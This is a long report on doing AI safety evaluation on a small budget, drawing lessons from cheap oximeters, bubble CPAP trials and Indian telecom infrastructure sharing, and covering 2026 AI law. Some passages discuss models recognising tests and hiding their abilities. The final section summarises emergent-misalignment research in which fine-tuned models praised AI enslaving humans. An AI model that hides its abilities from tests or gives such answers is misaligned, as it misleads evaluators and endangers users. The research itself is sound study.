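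General Electric's MAC 400 is a portable electrocardiograph, which records the heart's electrical signals. GE's engineers in India cut the controls to four buttons, replaced the bulky printer with a small one of the kind used in ticket machines, and made the device run on batteries. They kept the printed heart trace that a doctor needs. The MAC 400 sold for about $800, compared with about $2,000 for a conventional machine. The familiar accounts of it describe its price and features but don't compare its traces with those of a full-size machine, so the example is better evidence about cost than about accuracy.

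### When cheap oximeters are wrong

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Testers can check the reading against an arterial blood sample, which gives a much more accurate measurement.

*The Accuracy of 6 Inexpensive Pulse Oximeters* (2016) reports such a check on 22 healthy volunteers. The researchers adjusted the gases the volunteers breathed to hold their blood oxygen saturation steady at 10 to 12 levels between 70% and 100%, and compared the oximeters' readings with measurements from 536 blood samples. Two of the six devices had a typical error below 3 percentage points and met the international accuracy standard. The other four had large errors when saturation fell below 80%, and the worst read 6.3 points too low on average. A buyer who tried one of these four on a healthy friend would probably have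 missed the problem, but accuracy matters most at low saturations, when the patient is in danger.

*The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and newer devices. Five of the 11 exceeded the US regulator's 3-point limit, including two that the regulator had cleared for sale. Both devices that cost about $199 passed, as did four of the nine that cost less than $60.

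The 3-point limit applies to the root mean square error, which is roughly

√(average error² + scatter²)

One low-cost device had an average error of zero but failed because its errors had a scatter of 3.4 points. Its high and low readings cancelled out in the average, but a patient gets only one reading, which may be inaccurate. Similarly, a tester can correct an AI judge model that always scores transcripts 10 points too high, but not one that scores some 10 points too high and others 10 points too low.

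Nine of the 11 devices also did worse on people with the darkest skin than on those with the lightest. The US rules required tests on at least ten people, of whom only two or 15% had to be "darkly pigmented", a term the rules didn't define. A device could pass and still be unreliable for many of its users. Likewise, a refusal test that works well in English may miss failures in Norwegian.

Rejecting every cheap oximeter would do harm too. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, a report by a *Lancet Global Health* commission, found that only 19% of people arriving at general hospitals in low- and middle-income countries had their oxygen levels measured. Dubowitz, Breyer and colleagues (2013) explain in *Accuracy of the Lifebox pulse oximeter during hypoxia in healthy volunteers* that the Lifebox project set out to make an inexpensive oximeter that met European and international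 standards. They found it about as accurate as approved devices from major manufacturers. Lifebox had chosen the required accuracy first, then looked for a cheap way to reach it.

### The same treatment in two hospitals

Bubble CPAP helps children with severe pneumonia breathe, and staff can build the device for as little as $3. Oxygen flows in through the nose, and a tube carries the outgoing breath into a bottle of water. The depth of the tube in the water sets the pressure, which helps keep the small air sacs in the lungs open.

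Chisti, Salam and colleagues (2015), in *Bubble continuous positive airway pressure for children with severe pneumonia and hypoxaemia*, built a bubble device from nasal prongs, drip tubing and a shampoo bottle. They tested it on children under five with low blood oxygen in the intensive care unit of a hospital in Dhaka, Bangladesh. McCollum, Mvalo and colleagues (2019), in *Bubble continuous positive airway pressure for children with high-risk conditions*, reported the opposite result from a larger trial in Malawi.

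| | Bangladesh | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Intensive care, with doctors | District hospital ward, no daily doctor |
| Device | Home-made | Commercial |
| Deaths with bubble CPAP | 3 of 79 (4%) | 53 of 321 (17%) |
| Deaths with standard low-flow oxygen | 10 of 67 (15%) | 35 of 323 (11%) |
| Risk of death relative to standard oxygen (95% range) | 0.25 (0.07–0.89) | 1.52 (1.02–2.27) |

The successful trial used the shampoo bottle, so cheap equipment can't explain the deaths in Malawi. Both trials stopped early, which tends to exaggerate effects, and both ranges come close to 1, the value for no effect. The true difference between the two hospitals may therefore be smaller than it looks.

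McCollum and colleagues discuss several explanations. A paediatrician visited the Malawian ward only once a fortnight, although the staff had trained for five days and the nurses had used bubble CPAP before. The trial also accepted very sick children whom the Bangladeshi trial would have excluded, and had no mechanical ventilator for those who got worse.

Feeding may have mattered too. A child who struggles to breathe can inhale food or vomit, so the plan was to feed most of the children through a tube. Nearly all qualified for a tube, but according to the records only 13% of those on bubble CPAP got one. The researchers' routine visits hadn't revealed how often staff skipped this step. Too much oxygen is another, less likely possibility, since the Bangladeshi trial used a similar oxygen source.

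Even in Dhaka, the cheap device depended on the hospital's infrastructure. The machines that supplied the oxygen eventually failed to keep up in 26 of 123 patients, and staff switched those children to the hospital's central oxygen supply, which district hospitals often lack.

A later trial supports the importance of supervision. In *Effectiveness of bubble continuous positive airway pressure for treatment of children*, Gebre, Haile and colleagues compared 12 general hospitals in Ethiopia, where general practitioners and paediatricians supervised the care. Treatment failed for 5 of 620 children in the hospitals with locally made bubble CPAP and for 21 of 620 in those with standard oxygen. Only 1% of the children on standard oxygen died, compared with 11% in Malawi. The Ethiopian children were probably much less sick, so the trial doesn't show that supervision would have saved the children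 in Malawi.

Staff also skip steps outside trials. In *Reach, implementation fidelity, and safety of bubble continuous positive airway pressure*, Ijaz, Shabbir and colleagues (2026) followed 88 children on bubble CPAP at two hospitals in Pakistan. They estimate that on a typical day, 56% of the children had continuous monitoring and only 46% were not fed by mouth.

### What a screening test misses

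Oximeters can be used for screening, as cheap AI tests are. A screening test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe models it clears.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a screening test has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It flags 19 of the 20 dangerous models and wrongly flags 196 of the 980 safe ones. The table compares this with a test that has 70% sensitivity.

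| | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models sent to full testing | 19 | 14 |
| Safe models sent to full testing | 196 | 196 |
| Total sent to full testing | 215 | 210 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 6 |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 0.13% | 0.76% |

The weaker test misses six times as many dangerous models but sends almost the same number to full testing, so someone who saw only that number would have no reason to suspect a problem. More than 99% of the cleared models are safe in both cases, but this is weak evidence that either test works well, because 98% of the models were safe before testing.

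If screening costs $30 a model and full testing costs $5,000, fully testing all 1,000 models would cost $5 million. Screening them first and fully testing only those flagged would cost $30,000 + 215 × $5,000 = $1.105 million with the better screening test and $1.08 million with the weaker one, so a developer comparing only costs would choose the weaker test.

For a developer with one model from this group, screening cuts the expected cost from $5,000 to about $1,105, but leaves a one-in-1,000 chance of clearing a dangerous model, or six in 1,000 with the weaker test. Across all 1,000 models, the better test saves about $3.9 million and misses one dangerous model. The savings aren't worth it if that model could do more than $3.9 million of damage and the developers could have afforded full testing. If they couldn't, the alternative is no testing, which misses all 20 dangerous models.

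A developer can usually raise sensitivity by flagging models at a lower score. If that raises sensitivity to 99% but lowers specificity to 60%, about 412 of every 1,000 models need full testing, nearly twice as many as before, and the first test misses about one dangerous model for every 5,000 models tested. The full test can also miss dangerous models. If it catches only 90% of those it receives, the original two-stage process misses about three of the 20 dangerous models instead of one.

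### Three rules for a cheaper AI test

The first rule is to set the minimum acceptable performance before cutting costs, as Lifebox did. A developer might decide that its agent must fail less than 1% of the time at a particular job. Showing this takes about 300 trials without a failure. If the developer can afford only 100, it can test fewer behaviours or make a weaker claim, but it shouldn't lower the standard without saying so. The 2025 review of companies' biology and chemistry tests similarly advises developers to announce in advance which results would worry them.

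The second is to validate the short test against the full one by running both on the same models. AI researchers already do this to compare rankings, but a developer who is screening models needs to compare which ones each test clears or flags. A short test can rank models in almost the same order as the full test and still clear one that the full test would have flagged.

The comparison has to include models that the cheap test cleared. If only flagged models go on to full testing, nobody finds the dangerous models that the cheap test missed, so it appears to miss none. Random checks of cleared models help, but the sample needs to be large. Fully testing a random 50 of the 790 models cleared by the weaker test above would have only about a 32% chance of finding any of the six dangerous ones.

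Testers also struggle to find enough dangerous models to measure sensitivity. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a test would have to flag 59 out of 59 dangerous models to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%. If it flags ten out of ten, its sensitivity could still be as low as 74%. Few developers have even ten, so testers make their own, as the SimpleAudit researchers did by removing models' refusals. Somewhat like the healthy volunteers in the oximeter studies, these altered models let testers control the condition they want to measure, but real cases may be harder to detect.

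The last rule is to test the cheap version where it will be used, with the people who will use it. A two-person start-up won't necessarily get the same results from an automated audit as the researchers who designed it. Its staff can skip reading transcripts when they are busy, just as busy hospital staff can skip feeding tubes. Before relying on an audit, the start-up could have its usual tester run it on a model with a known fault to see whether they find the fault. AI research directly supports testing in the setting where the model will be used, since changing the scaffold can change both an agent's score and which model looks best.

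### Where the analogy breaks down

Testers can check an oximeter against arterial blood measurements, which are close to the truth. An AI developer can check a cheap test only against the full evaluation, which can itself be wrong. Even the trial with 153 novices couldn't settle how much AI helped them. Validation therefore shows that the cheap test leads to the same decisions as the full one, not that it detects danger. The two tests can agree perfectly and both be wrong if they use too few tokens.

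AI models also change within months, whereas an oxygen saturation of 85% means much the same as it did ten years ago. If 200 of the 1,000 models were dangerous instead of 20, the same test with 95% sensitivity would miss ten rather than one. Its sensitivity could also fall, because newer models may be dangerous in ways that the old questions don't cover. A validation result should therefore have an expiry date, and the developer should repeat the comparison when it changes its base model.

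The biggest difference from a blood test is that a model may react to being tested. Cheap tests are often more artificial than full ones, so a model may recognise them more easily. A cheap test would then be least sensitive to models that hide their abilities, which are some of the most important to catch. Validating the test on altered models that hide nothing wouldn't reveal this weakness.

AI testers have one advantage in that they can deliberately make a dangerous model, copy it exactly and test it thousands of times, which no doctor could do with a patient.

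The rule about the performance floor still applies despite all of these differences, because it concerns how much risk the developer will accept. Testing under real conditions matters even more for AI, since a realistic setting also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Validation is possible only in a weaker form. A developer could truthfully report that its short test led to the same decision as the full test for 28 of 30 model versions in November 2026, but not that the short test detects 93% of dangerous models.

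## What do low-cost telephone networks teach about sharing the cost of testing?

Indian telephone networks became cheap partly because companies stopped paying separately for the same things. One public laboratory designed a village exchange that dozens of manufacturers could build, and rival operators put their antennas on the same towers. AI developers can similarly share tests and testing tools. Sharing results is harder because each result comes from one model in one set-up.

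### One exchange design for thousands of villages

In 1980, India had fewer than 2.5 million telephones for 700 million people, and 97% of its villages had none. The smallest telephone exchanges made in the United States and Europe handled 4,000 to 10,000 lines, while an Indian village needed 100 or 200. Digital exchanges also needed air conditioning, which was impractical in villages where the power kept failing. *Development, Democracy, and the Village Telephone* (Pitroda, 1993) describes how the Centre for Development of Telematics (C-DOT), a government-funded laboratory with Pitroda as its main adviser, solved both problems.

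C-DOT began work in August 1984 with about $36 million and a deadline of 36 months. Its engineers chose low-power chips that ran slightly slower but gave off less heat. They also spread out the circuits and made the sealed cabinet larger than necessary so that heat could rise and escape through the top. The exchange served 128 lines without air conditioning and cost about $8,000, or $62.50 a line. Down To Earth's *Hellocalling anywhere* reports that if a circuit board failed, a duplicate took over, and someone without special training could swap the faulty one and send it to a central repair shop. The article's author had sat on C-DOT's board.

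The first exchange opened in the southern town of Kittur in July 1986, according to C-DOT's *Journey*, and India had more than 12,500 of them by March 1994. Divided among them, the $36 million comes to about $2,900 per exchange. If only one village had used the design, it would have cost that village the full $36 million. The per-exchange figure is rough because the money also paid for larger exchanges and C-DOT kept spending after 1987.

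It's unclear how much India saved, because Pitroda gives no price for an imported exchange. A village using 100 lines of a 4,000-line exchange would have left 97.5% of it idle. C-DOT did less well in the cities, where its large exchange was late. A 10,000-line exchange in Bangalore entered service only in early 1992, more than four years after the 36-month deadline.

India also had people share telephones. Even with four times as many lines, it would have had only one for every 50 people, so the government put metered phones in shops and bazaars, and the people who looked after them earned a commission of 20% to 25%. Similarly, a small AI developer might need a practice network for hacking tests only a few days a year, so it would do better to borrow one than build one.

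### Paying for calls instead of equipment

In 2002, the mobile operator Bharti Airtel set out to have the lowest cost per minute in its industry, according to a teaching case from WDI Publishing. Two years later it signed a three-year contract worth about $400 million with Ericsson, which took on about 250 of Airtel's technical staff and agreed to supply network capacity as Airtel needed it. Airtel had a similar arrangement with Nokia Siemens Networks.

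In *Don Price, director of technology, Bharti Airtel* (Hibberd, 2008), Price explained the reasoning behind Airtel's new supplier contracts. A supplier that sells equipment earns more by recommending more of it. Once Airtel paid for the traffic the network carried, every extra box cost the supplier money. Price gave the example of a network in Mumbai for which Airtel's engineers would ask for 750 sites. A supplier would recommend 1,000 under the old contracts and manage with 500 under the new ones. Those numbers are illustrative, and Price didn't say how much money Airtel saved. By then, about 200 Airtel employees managed a network with more than 60 million subscribers. New sites went up at about 3,000 a month, compared with 400 when Airtel built them itself.

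Price mainly complained about subcontracting. The supplier passed work to other firms, which passed it on again, until someone six months out of college was designing part of the network. Price tolerated this as long as measures such as dropped calls kept improving. Airtel also outgrew a separate contract under which IBM ran its computer systems for a share of Airtel's revenue. Forrester's *Bharti Airtel Finally Says “Yes” To IBM* reports that the 2014 renewal was for five years instead of ten, and that Airtel planned to build up its own technical skills.

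A small AI developer could pay an outside tester a fixed fee, rather than an hourly rate, to test for a list of behaviours. The tester would then have a reason to reuse scaffolds and drop uninformative tasks, but also to stop too soon. Airtel's customers noticed dropped calls immediately, but nobody notices when a tester misses a dangerous ability because it used too few tokens. The contract therefore has to specify the token limit and the number of attempts.

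### Rivals on the same tower

Rediff's *Bharti, Idea, Vodafone to share infrastructure* (2007) reports that Airtel, Vodafone and Idea, then India's three largest operators using the GSM standard, set up a joint company in December 2007 to run 70,000 tower sites and rent space to any operator. The operators share the mast, shelter and power supply, but each installs its own radio equipment. By September 2026, the company, Indus Towers, had 270,480 towers carrying 440,153 installations, or about 1.6 per tower.

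This kind of sharing saves 16% to 35% of both capital and operating costs, according to European regulators' figures reported by their joint body, BEREC (2018). EY's *From evolution to revolution*, written with the Indian tower industry's association, gives the same ranges, so it probably isn't a separate measurement. For India, Bain & Company's *How global telcos can profit from India's wireless experience* estimates that sharing saves up to 25% of tower costs.

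The saving depends on how much of the total cost the users can share. If the shareable part is a fraction *s* of the total and *n* users split it equally, each saves

*s* × (1 − 1/*n*)

Two operators that can share half their costs save 25% each. For an AI test, the shareable part can be much larger. Writing 50 new agent tasks costs about $21,000 at the rates used earlier, and running them five times on a mid-priced model costs $300. If ten developers split the cost of writing, each would pay $2,400 instead of $21,300, a saving of 89%. If free tasks already exist, each developer pays only the $300, and developers can reduce that by sharing results.

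Sharing towers has created new problems. In 2022, unnamed sources said that Vodafone Idea, formed when two of the founders merged, owed Indus Towers about 68 billion rupees (over $800 million). Indus Towers threatened to cut off its access, according to Outlook Business' *Indus Towers Asks Vodafone Idea To Clear Dues For Business Continuity Post-November*. Vodafone Idea later paid part of the debt, and IIFL's *Indus Towers’ doubtful receivables from Vodafone Idea slips in Q2* (2024) reports that 35 billion rupees was in doubt in September 2024. BEREC adds that joint decisions take longer and that sharing leaves fewer independent networks to fall back on in an emergency. Similarly, a free AI test is fragile if it depends on one funder or a few volunteers.

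### How a phone passes one test for many networks

A phone works on hundreds of networks because manufacturers and operators have agreed how it should behave. 3GPP, a partnership of standards organisations, writes the technical specifications and the matching tests. The Global Certification Forum, founded in 1999, sets the tests a phone must pass for certification. The manufacturer pays for these tests once, and operators in many countries accept the result. If 100 new phones each needed separate testing by 50 operators, the industry would pay for 5,000 rounds of tests instead of 100. The real saving is smaller because some operators add their own tests.

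Governments have similar agreements for telecoms equipment. Under the arrangement between Asia-Pacific economies, a country can accept another's test reports but decide for itself whether the equipment passes, or it can accept the other country's certificate as well. AI developers could use the first approach now. For example, a hospital and a games company could share one set of transcripts but reach different conclusions about whether the model is safe enough for their own uses.

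Certification rules also reduce testing for products built from tested parts. The maker of a smart electricity meter can buy a certified radio module and then test mainly what its own design could have changed, such as the antenna's performance. A developer that adds instructions and tools to an unmodified model can take a similar approach, although tools can change much more than an antenna can. A developer that fine-tunes the model has changed the tested part itself, so it needs to test much more.

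### What AI developers can share already

Inspect Evals, a free collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework, is probably the most useful shared resource for a small developer. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the institute created it with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. By July 2025 it had more than 70 tests, including Cybench. Volunteers in five-week groups adapt tests from published papers and check that a leading model's score comes within 5% of the original. When a full run would cost too much, they check a random sample, which makes small differences harder to detect. If a model's true score is 80%, its score on a random sample of 100 questions would be off by more than five percentage points about one time in six by chance alone.

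The collection's maintainers chose not to tune prompts or scaffolds for each model, so that comparisons stay consistent. The default settings may therefore understate a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer testing for them has to do its own elicitation.

Every Eval Ever is a common format and public repository for evaluation results. It launched in February 2026, and both developers and outside evaluators can contribute, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that free converters translate records from Inspect and two other popular frameworks into this format, and that the project has collected results for nearly 5,800 models on 633 benchmarks.

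AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to a certificate. Its first full version, in December 2024, used 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and gave each model one of five grades. Developers can practise on a free sample of the prompts, but only MLCommons can give an official grade. The prompts test single replies from a chatbot, so a good grade doesn't show what an agent would do with a password it finds.

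Governments mostly offer tools. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrate on testing leading models, so a small developer can't count on either to test its own. Singapore has run a pilot that matched companies deploying AI with specialist testing firms. India subsidises computing for start-ups and researchers, and in 2025 it announced a safety institute organised as a network of research bodies.

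Some AI companies donate credits for using their models. OpenAI's programme for researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits, enough for four runs of the 50-task agent test on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has a similar programme for safety research. A company that only wants to test its own product may not qualify.

| Resource | Who can use it | Cost | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
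| Inspect and Inspect Evals (UK) | Anyone | Free, plus tokens | Choose tests, add elicitation, read transcripts |
| Every Eval Ever | Anyone | Free | Check that a result applies to its own model |
| AILuminate | Anyone for the sample; official grades through MLCommons | Sample free; official test by arrangement | Test agents and dangerous capabilities |
| Dioptra (US) | Anyone | Free, plus computing | Set up the software and supply the tests |
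| Project Moonshot (Singapore) | Anyone | Free, plus tokens | Write tests for its own product |
| Subsidised computing (India) | Approved start-ups and researchers | Part of the normal price | Everything except supply the chips |
| Donated credits | Approved researchers | Free up to a limit | All the labour, usually on the donor's models only |

None of these resources pays for the developer's own time.

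### Can one developer use another's result?

Hugging Face argues that the field wastes money by repeating the same evaluations. An AI company, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model because the others published only a final score. Using a result twice halves the cost, while shortening an agent test cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5, according to Hugging Face's own figures. Its claim that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined therefore looks doubtful. But reuse doesn't discard any tasks, and a developer can both reuse results and shorten tests.

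The obstacle to sharing the cost of testing is that two runs of the same test may measure different things. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that scores differ between evaluation frameworks. Abbas and colleagues often found that their scores differed from published ones because the original researchers hadn't reported details such as the exact version of the hosted model or how much randomness they allowed in its answers.

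| What can differ | Why it matters | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Providers update hosted models, and fine-tuning changes the weights | Exact version, a digital fingerprint of any weight file, date of the test |
| Hosting | One provider may filter prompts or compress the weights | Provider, filters, degree of compression |
| Scaffold | The same model can score very differently in another scaffold | Scaffold version, tools, standing instructions |
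| Settings | A low token limit can hide an ability | Token limit, reasoning effort, randomness, number of attempts |
| Scoring | Judge models make different mistakes | Test version, judge, grading instructions, every answer |

A common format helps only if people fill it in. At least one published version of the Every Eval Ever format requires the date when someone collected a result but not the date of the test. The test date matters more for a hosted model that changes every few weeks.

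A test result showing that a model has a dangerous capability is more useful to other developers than one that finds no such capability. If someone else's agent broke into a practice network using a particular model, a developer with the same model and equally good tools should assume that its own agent could too. If the other agent couldn't break in, one with a better scaffold still might. A developer can therefore use another developer's finding of a dangerous capability to decide against a release or go straight to the expensive test, but a finding of no such capability isn't enough to justify skipping that test.

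For question sets, a developer can run a small check to see whether a shared result applies to its own set-up. It picks 60 of the published questions at random, runs them and compares each grade with the published one. If all 60 match, then by the rule of three, fewer than 5% of the remaining grades would probably differ. The check costs about a dollar at the prices given earlier. A few mismatches may be due to randomness, and rerunning those questions several times will usually show whether they are.

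Fine-tuners have the most to gain, because they need scores for both the base model and their own version. If a complete record exists for the base model and they can match its set-up, they need to pay only for testing their own version.

### Leaked questions and shared mistakes

A shared test is more likely to leak into training data, because more people copy and discuss it. Keeping some of the questions private reduces this problem, and AILuminate's makers withheld half of the original 24,000 prompts for official grading. But when a tester sends private questions to a hosted model, the provider's servers receive every one. Abbas and colleagues note that no standard way exists to use private test sets without this risk, and they call for a trusted central procedure. A small developer could avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own machine.

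Test makers can also rotate the questions, perhaps replacing a quarter of them every few months. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones. The new questions may be harder, or the model may have memorised some of the old ones. Testing a model trained before either set existed can show which. If its score also drops by ten points, the new questions are harder. If its score stays the same, the newer model has probably seen the old questions. However, published item calibrations won't cover the new questions until someone has tested many models on them.

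Abbas and colleagues also worry that a mistake in a central collection could spread to everyone who uses it, and that a few popular tests could crowd out others. A mistake has spread this way on a small scale. In the original version of TAU-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, according to Hugging Face, and every developer that used those tasks inherited the error.

Private tests have mistakes too, though, and fewer people look for them. When somebody corrects a shared test, all its users benefit. The best protection is probably to run a do-nothing agent first, which costs almost nothing, and to use a second, unrelated test for any claim that a release depends on. The two tests should use different judge models, or the same grading mistake could affect both.

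### Who pays the evaluator?

Someone has to fund a free test, and the funder may care about the results. The UK institute paid for the maintenance of Inspect Evals, and the foundation Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer programme. MLCommons's members include AI companies. A researcher who relies on a company's donated credits may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company, even if nobody has asked the researcher to withhold them.

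Airtel's experience is a poor guide to choosing a safety evaluator. Price preferred a network manager that also sold Airtel billions of dollars' worth of equipment, because a 2% penalty would then be a large sum. An evaluator that earns large sums from a developer has just as much to lose, but it may find that the easiest way to protect that income is to report favorable results.

Limited access also constrains evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. It proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal signals and get substantial information about it. At the highest, they get comprehensive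 information and full access to the model's internals, and can fine-tune it. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also increases the risk of leaks and takes up the company's staff time.

A small developer that plans to publish its weights can give evaluators the highest level of model access at almost no cost by sending them the files a few weeks early. A developer that builds on someone else's hosted model can offer only as much access as the provider allows.

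Several precautions against a funder's influence are also cheap. The developer and evaluator can agree before testing that the evaluator will publish the result whatever it is, along with the token limit and the time allowed. The evaluator can post its full records, except for hazardous details, so that someone with a different funder can check them. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need to keep access to the model version they tested, even after an update replaces it, or nobody can repeat the test.

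### Nobody has specified a safe model

Laboratories can pass or fail a phone because engineers have written down what it should do. If a network signals a phone to lower its transmission power, the specification gives the correct response and the permitted error, so any competent laboratory should reach the same verdict. There is no agreed specification of a safe AI model. Whether a model should explain how a poison works depends on who is asking and what else they know, and reasonable people disagree even when they have all the facts.

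AILuminate avoids this problem by comparing models with one another. In its first version, a grade of "Good" meant a model gave roughly as many unsafe answers as a reference built from existing open models. If every model became more dangerous in the same way, the grades might not change. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which sets standards for telephone equipment, took another approach in its voluntary 2023 standard on AI fairness. The standard sets a testing procedure but has users determine acceptable thresholds for their own case.

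Common standards are realistic for narrower claims. Two laboratories could agree on what counts as running Cybench correctly, down to the token limit and the number of attempts, and then accept each other's scores. They could do the same for tests of a specific rule, such as one that forbids an agent from sending email without approval. Developers would still need another way to decide what Cybench score is too high.

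Phone certification also works because operators can refuse to sell uncertified phones. They have reason to refuse, because a faulty phone disrupts their network and annoys their customers. The harm from an unsafe AI model, by contrast, often falls on people who never bought or used it. Cloud companies, insurers and large customers could insist on shared tests, but they have less to lose than an operator whose network stops working.

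## What should a developer with a small budget test, and in what order?

A small developer should first test what it has changed, then how its product could harm its users, and finally the dangers its base model already posed. The law sets almost no minimum for testing, so the developer has to make most of these choices itself.

Take a start-up that builds a customer-service agent for online shops. It fine-tunes a downloadable model with 30 billion parameters on 20,000 past support conversations and sets aside several thousand more for testing. The agent runs on the start-up's own servers and can look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds of up to $50.

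### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main AI safety laws in the United States or the European Union requires this start-up to run a safety evaluation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That much computing would cost about $174 million on chips that each do 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rent for $2.50 an hour. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

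The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave the state's RAISE Act the same two thresholds. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment also dropped the original act's coverage of models made by distillation, a cheap technique in which a small model learns from a large one's answers. Illinois copied much of both laws but is the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

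| Law | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 | Main safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force | Safety framework and test summaries (large developers); incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
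| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, plus yearly audits of large developers from 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Roughly above 10<sup>23</sup> operations; more duties above 10<sup>25</sup> | In force, with fines since 2 August 2026 | Documentation; safety tests only in the upper tier |

A start-up that fine-tunes a very large model should check whether the definitions in these laws cover it. Under all three state laws, the computing used to train the original model counts, along with the fine-tuner's own, toward the threshold for a frontier model. But in California a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself, so a fine-tuner appears to be exempt. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before signature, is less clear on this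 point.

These limits may change. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

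The European thresholds are much lower. At the same chip price, 10<sup>23</sup> operations cost about $174,000, so a small laboratory that trains from scratch can cross that threshold. It must then write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that releases its model under a genuinely open licence and earns no money from it is exempt from the first two requirements.

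A fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. If the start-up's base model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training took 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a third of that is 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Fine-tuning with three passes over 20,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each takes about 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Even a fine-tuner above the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data.

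If a fine-tuner can't find or estimate the original figure, the limit for most models falls to a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, according to the law firm Freshfields. That much computing costs about $58,000, which some small developers could spend. The one-third rule is also a crude measure of change, because lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge have seen institutions use fairly little training data to quickly change what a downloadable model can do. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

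In July 2026, an amending regulation simplified documentation for small firms and postponed the rules for high-risk uses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Since 2 August 2026, a helpdesk chatbot has had to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, and this is the duty most likely to affect the start-up.

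Ordinary law matters more to this product than any of these thresholds. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The start-up should therefore test for false promises even though no AI safety law mentions them.

### When can a fine-tuner rely on the base model's results?

After fine-tuning, a model's earlier test results for dangerous abilities are usually more reliable than those for behaviour. Fine-tuning on twenty thousand conversations about late parcels is unlikely to teach a model virology, but it can easily change how the model responds to an angry customer or a harmful request.

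| Published result for the base model | Can the fine-tuner rely on it? | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| It has a dangerous ability | Yes, assume the new version has it too | None needed |
| It lacks a dangerous ability | Only if the new data and tools add nothing relevant and the original test used enough tokens | The same questions on both versions, plus a few tasks with the new tools |
| It refuses harmful requests | No | The same prompts on both versions |
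| It acts honestly and within its instructions | No | Tasks from the actual product |

To check knowledge, the start-up can run WMDP's 1,273 biology questions on both versions. If 100 answers change, about half for the better and half for the worse, the difference between the two scores is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way. A rise of two points or more would be a reason to look through the training data, but a smaller one could be chance.

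The base model's results may be missing or too vague to use, as they are for most downloadable models. The start-up can still compare the two versions, but it won't know whether the base model was acceptable.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on one narrow fault can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised the enslavement of humans by AI, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. On a broader set, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

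The effect nearly vanished when the researchers changed the training requests to have users ask for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its user.

Later work found the effect in other models and with other data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were then misaligned, and even a model with half a billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on only a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

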